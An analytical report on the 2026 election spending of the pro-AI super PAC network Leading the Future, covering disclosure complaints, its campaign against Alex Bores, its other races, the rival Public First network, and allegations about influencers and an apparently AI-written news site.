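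The Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint with the FEC on 5 May 2026, alleging that Think Big and American Mission hid which firms they were really paying. According to Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*, Think Big reported 96.8 per cent of its spending, over $6.4 million, as payments to one new company, Lantern Production Consultants. American Mission reported 94.4 per cent, over $4.1 million, as payments to another, Summit Ridge Media Group. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) adds that both companies were registered in Delaware on the same day and gave mail centres as their addresses.

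Although a committee may hire a contractor that hires others, the Campaign Legal Center argues that a committee may not use a shell company to keep the real suppliers' names out of its reports. The group doubts that two unknown companies could have provided everything from text messages to television advertising. It suggests that established consultants may not have wanted to be seen working against AI regulation, or for a network that helps both parties. That is plausible, but the group infers it from the companies' age and the range of their services, and its complaint names no hidden supplier.

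The sums have since grown. By late October 2026, Think Big had reported spending $21.3 million through Lantern, and American Mission had reported spending $17.4 million through Summit Ridge, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept. Their combined total was $38.7 million.

Tech Oversight, an advocacy group critical of the large technology companies, made a similar charge against the lead committee in an April 2026 press release, saying that the committee hides its consultants behind a firm called Prusik Partners. The committee's 2025 report shows that it paid Prusik about $386,000, or 72 per cent of its operating costs, for work including management consulting, legal fees and website services. Those sums are small compared with the affiliates' spending, but here too one company provides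 many different services.

The FEC report discloses Conway's own gift, including his name, his employer, the date and the amount. But the practice makes it harder to find out who did the work his money helped pay for.

Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment but had earlier told Wired that its tactics were legal. The FEC could not rule on whether they were, because in late October it still had too few commissioners to act on complaints.

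## What the network did in the 2026 elections, and the criticism

### The attack on Alex Bores

Think Big's largest target by far was Alex Bores, a Democrat and former computer engineer who represented Manhattan's East Side in the New York State Assembly. Bores co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state AI safety law. In 2026 he ran for Congress in New York's 12th District, where Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring. The district is so heavily Democratic that the party's primary on 23 June in effect chose the next member.

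The RAISE Act was the second state law to require major AI developers to publish safety plans, according to The Guardian's *New York City House primary emerges as key battleground* (2026). Before signing it in 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded legislators to weaken the reporting duties and cut the penalties, which brought the law closer to California's. The network supports the final version. It opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for a stricter one, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026).

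The Guardian reports that Bores's campaign was under attack on television, by text message and in the mail by August 2025. The filings suggest the attacks began later. The FEC's *PAC Table 3a* (2026) confirms that Think Big's only campaign spending in 2025 was the small first payment of 10 December. The weakened RAISE Act was law by the end of that year, so Think Big spent about $8 million against Bores when it could no longer change the bill that had provoked it. It could still keep him out of Congress and warn other legislators.

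In the primaries, advertising funded by the AI industry mostly avoided AI. NBC News found that the early advertisements dealt with immigration enforcement, Trump and health care, and left out the AI policy the groups disagreed about.

Transformer's tracker puts Think Big's spending against Bores at $8.16 million. Public First, the rival network, spent money to support him. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counted $21.3 million from the two networks together, which leaves about $13 million for Public First. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, gives a higher figure of $19 million for all the super PACs that backed Bores over AI safety. Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, reports that outside groups spent more than $40 million on the race, the most in any House primary of the cycle.

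If Think Big drew evenly on everything it had raised by mid-October, about $163,000 of Conway's gift went towards defeating Bores, but the actual amount could be anything up to his entire gift.

### Why Bores lost

Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly, won the primary. He led Bores by 39 per cent to 35 with 85 per cent of the vote counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026).

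The network had little reason to celebrate Lasher's win. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). In his victory speech, he told the two AI companies associated with the race, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

Lasher had other advantages. City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026) reported that Nadler had chosen him as successor and that he had once worked for Hochul, who celebrated with him on election night. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reported that a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million promoting him. Rogelberg wrote that observers had expected Lasher to win.

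Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, argued that the attacks helped Bores. He told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the network got involved, and that the backlash took him "within a few thousand votes" of the seat. This is partly plausible, because the attacks made Bores nationally known. But Calvin is an ally, and Bores might have risen anyway as voters got to know the candidates. Bores also benefited from at least $13 million of friendly AI money, which probably would not have arrived without the attacks.

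The margin was about four points, so the $8 million could have decided the race, or it could have made it closer than it would have been. When Axios asked about the result, Josh Vlasto, the network's co-leader, didn't claim credit and said only that the network would keep backing candidates who supported a national framework.

The network may have cared less about the result in one district than about its effect on other politicians. Molly White, who runs Citation Needed, said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that one junior member would have little influence over AI law, and that these super PACs mainly wanted to send a message to other candidates. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress told Rogelberg the message was that politicians who push for AI rules without the industry's input become targets.

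A co-sponsor of the same law won in New York, which made that message less clear. On the same day, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who had defied White House pressure over an AI transparency bill, won his state senate race.

### Think Big's other races

Apart from Bores, Think Big spent about $10.6 million, all of it supporting 16 Democrats. Eleven of them were already in the House. Six of the 16 show the range, with the sums as Transformer listed them on 1 December 2026:

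| Candidate | District | Think Big's spending | Democratic primary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jesse Jackson Jr. | Illinois 2nd | $1.43 million | Lost |
| Melissa Bean | Illinois 8th | $1.14 million | Won |
| Ritchie Torres | New York 15th | $1.12 million | Won |
| Rob Menendez | New Jersey 8th | $638,280 | Won |
| Jared Moskowitz | Florida 25th | $309,574 | Won |
| Val Hoyle | Oregon 4th | $292,419 | Won |

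Jackson, a former congressman who had pleaded guilty in a fraud case in 2013, lost to Donna Miller, a county commissioner. *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries* (Brown, 2026) reported that Public First's Democratic committee had spent about $1 million against him. Bean won, but she also had substantial help from Elect Chicago Women, a group aligned with the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC. The group spent $9.8 million on her and one other House candidate, according to *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers* (Axios, 2026).

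CNBC found that 25 of the 28 candidates backed across the whole network had won their primaries by early July. Two had not yet faced voters, and only Jackson had lost. This record is less impressive than it looks because sitting members of Congress rarely lose primaries. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how the crypto industry's committees give fairly small sums to candidates who will win anyway, which rewards friends and improves the committees' win rate. Think Big's list fits that description well, apart from the open seats.

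### The race for Pelosi's seat

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, won Nancy Pelosi's San Francisco seat in November. Think Big did not spend for or against him. Citation Needed's *Networks* shows that the network's three main super PACs together spent $8 million against Democrats, about what the Bores campaign alone cost. Conway is not known to have spent on Wiener's race either.

This is odd if the network opposed Bores because he had wanted a stricter law than the one his state adopted, since Wiener's SB 1047 also went well beyond California's eventual law. The network has not explained why it treated the two differently. It may have thought Wiener too strong in San Francisco, or decided after New York that another such fight would backfire. Wiener's race also doesn't support the unconfirmed allegation that Conway threatened Wiener's career in 2024, though Conway was only a donor to Think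 Big and is not known to have had a say in its targets.

### A quiet general election

After the primaries the network limited its spending. By 26 October it had spent only $7.4 million on general election races, according to Sledge's analysis. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the network spent about $10 million on the general election in total, mostly in safe seats, and had just over $20 million left.

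Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group critical of corporate money in politics, told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that wants tougher AI rules, commissioned a poll of likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. It found that about three quarters would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC had helped, Bot Mutiny reported. The network may also have seen better value in safe seats, or wanted to save money for the next Congress.

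The largest sum spent on a competitive race went to a candidate who lost. American Mission and the pro-data-centre super PAC Building the Future spent $4.8 million over the cycle on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1 per cent to 46.7, according to Sataua. Aaron Flint, American Mission's candidate in Montana's 1st District, also conceded. White (2026) reported in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that the network had spent $509,000 helping Laurie Buckhout through the Republican primary in North Carolina's 1st District, and that she lost to the sitting Democrat.

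Think Big did better. Torres won his safe seat, and Moskowitz won a closer race by 51.5 per cent to 46.4. Public First's Republican committee had spent $857,426 on his opponent, more than twice what Think Big spent on Moskowitz.

Party probably explains the split between the two affiliates better than AI does. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress, and most Republicans in close races lost whichever AI network backed them. But AI was still relevant, since voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day, according to Stan.

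White's verdict that "crypto and AI lost the midterms" also relies heavily on crypto's losses. The most expensive was in Ohio, where crypto groups spent $64 million trying to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, but he won. Brown's earlier race had prompted Conway to leave Fairshake.

### Buying influence, and hiding the subject

Critics' broadest complaint is that AI investors are trying to choose the people who will regulate them. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* calculates that crypto, AI, large technology and online betting companies supplied $294 million of the $517 million that corporations had reported spending on the 2026 elections. Tech Oversight called on five House Democrats the network had endorsed, including Yvette Clarke of New York, to disavow it.

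The network replies that it wants national rules that both parties can support, and its endorsements are evidence of this. When it endorsed Torres, Menendez and Hoyle, all three had already said that AI needed regulation, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC endorses three Dems*. Vlasto also denied to CNBC that the network opposed state laws as such, citing its support for the final RAISE Act.

The charge that the network opposes all regulation is too strong. The Bores campaign supports a narrower charge, that the network will accept rules the industry can tolerate but punishes legislators who push for stricter ones. A national law that overrode state laws would make such legislators less of a problem for the network, because they could no longer try stricter rules in one state first.

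Critics also object that the advertisements hide what the groups want. Brown found that the flyers and television spots in Illinois "only occasionally alluded to their industries". Adam Green of the Progressive Change Campaign Committee, which supports candidates opposed to corporate influence, complained that corporate money was presenting its preferred candidates as "fearless progressives". The network is not unusual in this, as AIPAC and Public First do the same.

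AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters in research that Rogelberg cites, so an advertisement about AI policy might not have moved many of them. But leaving AI out of the advertisements also meant that few voters learned why a group of technology investors cared who represented them.

### Influencers, an anonymous account and a fake newsroom

Of the allegations about the network's conduct outside its advertising, the best supported concerns Build American AI, its non-profit. WIRED reported that it paid TikTok and Instagram influencers, through outside firms, to promote American AI and warn about China. The campaign sought influencers with "left-of-center" audiences, according to The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026). *The Influence Machine*, a critical newsletter article, adds that viewers were not told who had paid.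 Paying people to express an opinion is common in politics, but hiding the payment makes an advertisement look like a personal view.

Acutus, an online news site, is harder to judge. Calvin thought an interview request from a reporter called Michael Chen was odd and sent it to Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, an AI safety non-profit. Johnston put the email and the site's articles through an AI detection tool, which indicated that AI had written nearly all of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists*. The site had published 94 articles, some with real quotations from people who had answered its questions.

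Johnston, in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, wrote that the network "appears to be funding" the site. His evidence is that the site has links to Novus Public Affairs, a public relations firm that names Targeted Victory as a client. Targeted Victory is the firm of Zac Moffatt, the network's other co-leader. That makes a connection possible, but Novus may have run the site for any of its many clients, and no payment from the network has come to light. Futurism called the evidence "not a smoking gun". According to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026), the network and OpenAI both distanced themselves from the site, which stopped publishing after the story appeared.

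A third allegation is that the network ran an X account called "Jonathan Doomer", which posed as an AI critic and called for political violence. QuitGPT's campaign site *Bleeding the Future* repeats the claim from posts by the Midas Project, qualifying it with "allegedly". If true, it would be the most serious of the three, but it remains an accusation by the network's opponents.

### The pledge campaign

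*Bleeding the Future* asks politicians to sign a pledge to reject the network's support. QuitGPT, which had organised a boycott of ChatGPT, runs it with more than 50 other organisations, including Indivisible and the Sunrise Movement. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts and Representatives Greg Casar of Texas and Pat Ryan of New York have signed.

Candidates who sign the pledge have no super PAC money to return, because super PACs don't give money to candidates, and they cannot stop a super PAC from running advertisements. They can refuse its endorsement and publicly condemn its spending. If voters dislike AI money as much as the poll suggests, this could make the network's help less valuable.

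The site also overstates its case by saying that "ChatGPT & Palantir" built the super PAC. The recorded donors include Brockman and Lonsdale's own company, but not OpenAI or Palantir, the data analysis firm Lonsdale co-founded. OpenAI said in June that no outside political group represented its views.

### Public First and Anthropic's money

Public First started a few months after Leading the Future, to counter it. Its leaders are Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. It has fought attempts to override state laws, but Carson told CNBC that preemption would be natural if Congress passed a comprehensive law. The two networks therefore disagree mainly about how much a federal law must contain before it replaces state laws.

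In 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the 501(c)(4) at the top of that network, on the condition that the group may use the money to educate the public about AI policy but not to influence elections. Brown nevertheless describes Anthropic as the funder of Public First's Democratic super PAC, and Citation Needed calls it the network's chief funder. Those descriptions are too simple given the restriction, but Anthropic isn't fully separate from the election spending, because if it pays for the educational work, Public First Action can spend more of its other donations on campaigns.

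Most of those other donors are unknown. Carson told CNBC that they include employees of OpenAI and Google, and Sledge reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million. Citation Needed notes that some critics suspect Anthropic of wanting rules that would help its own business. Leading the Future's backers face the same suspicion, but a financial interest does not show that the proposed rules are bad in either case.

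### Brockman steps back

The network expected Brockman and his wife, Anna, to give a second $25 million in early 2026. In June, Brockman told OpenAI staff in a message that he had no plans to give it and that he felt "terrible" about how much of a distraction the super PAC had become. The message became public only on 30 September, when The New York Times reported it, according to Stan.

Brockman had already said in May that he disagreed with some of the network's spending decisions, and OpenAI employees had criticised his gift as an attempt to block regulation. In July a group of them said they would pool more than $200,000 for Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC. It credited his change of mind to pressure from inside and outside the company. His message partly supports this, though he blamed the distraction and did not reject the network's aims. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,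 went further, saying that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Conway has not announced any such change. He is not known to have promised a second donation, so the fact that he has not made one is not evidence that he withdrew.

Conway has also faced much less pressure. The campaign site names Brockman, Lonsdale and Marc Andreessen "among others" as the people behind the super PAC. *The Influence Machine* lists Conway among the funders but does not criticize him separately. The harshest criticism of Conway by name concerns his lobbying against SB 1047 in 2024, before the network existed. None of the conduct allegations involves him personally.

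Conway left Fairshake over its campaign against Brown, but he is not known to have objected to Think Big's campaign against Bores. One important difference is that the Democrats would lose a Senate seat if Brown was defeated, whereas New York's 12th District would have elected a Democrat whoever won the primary.
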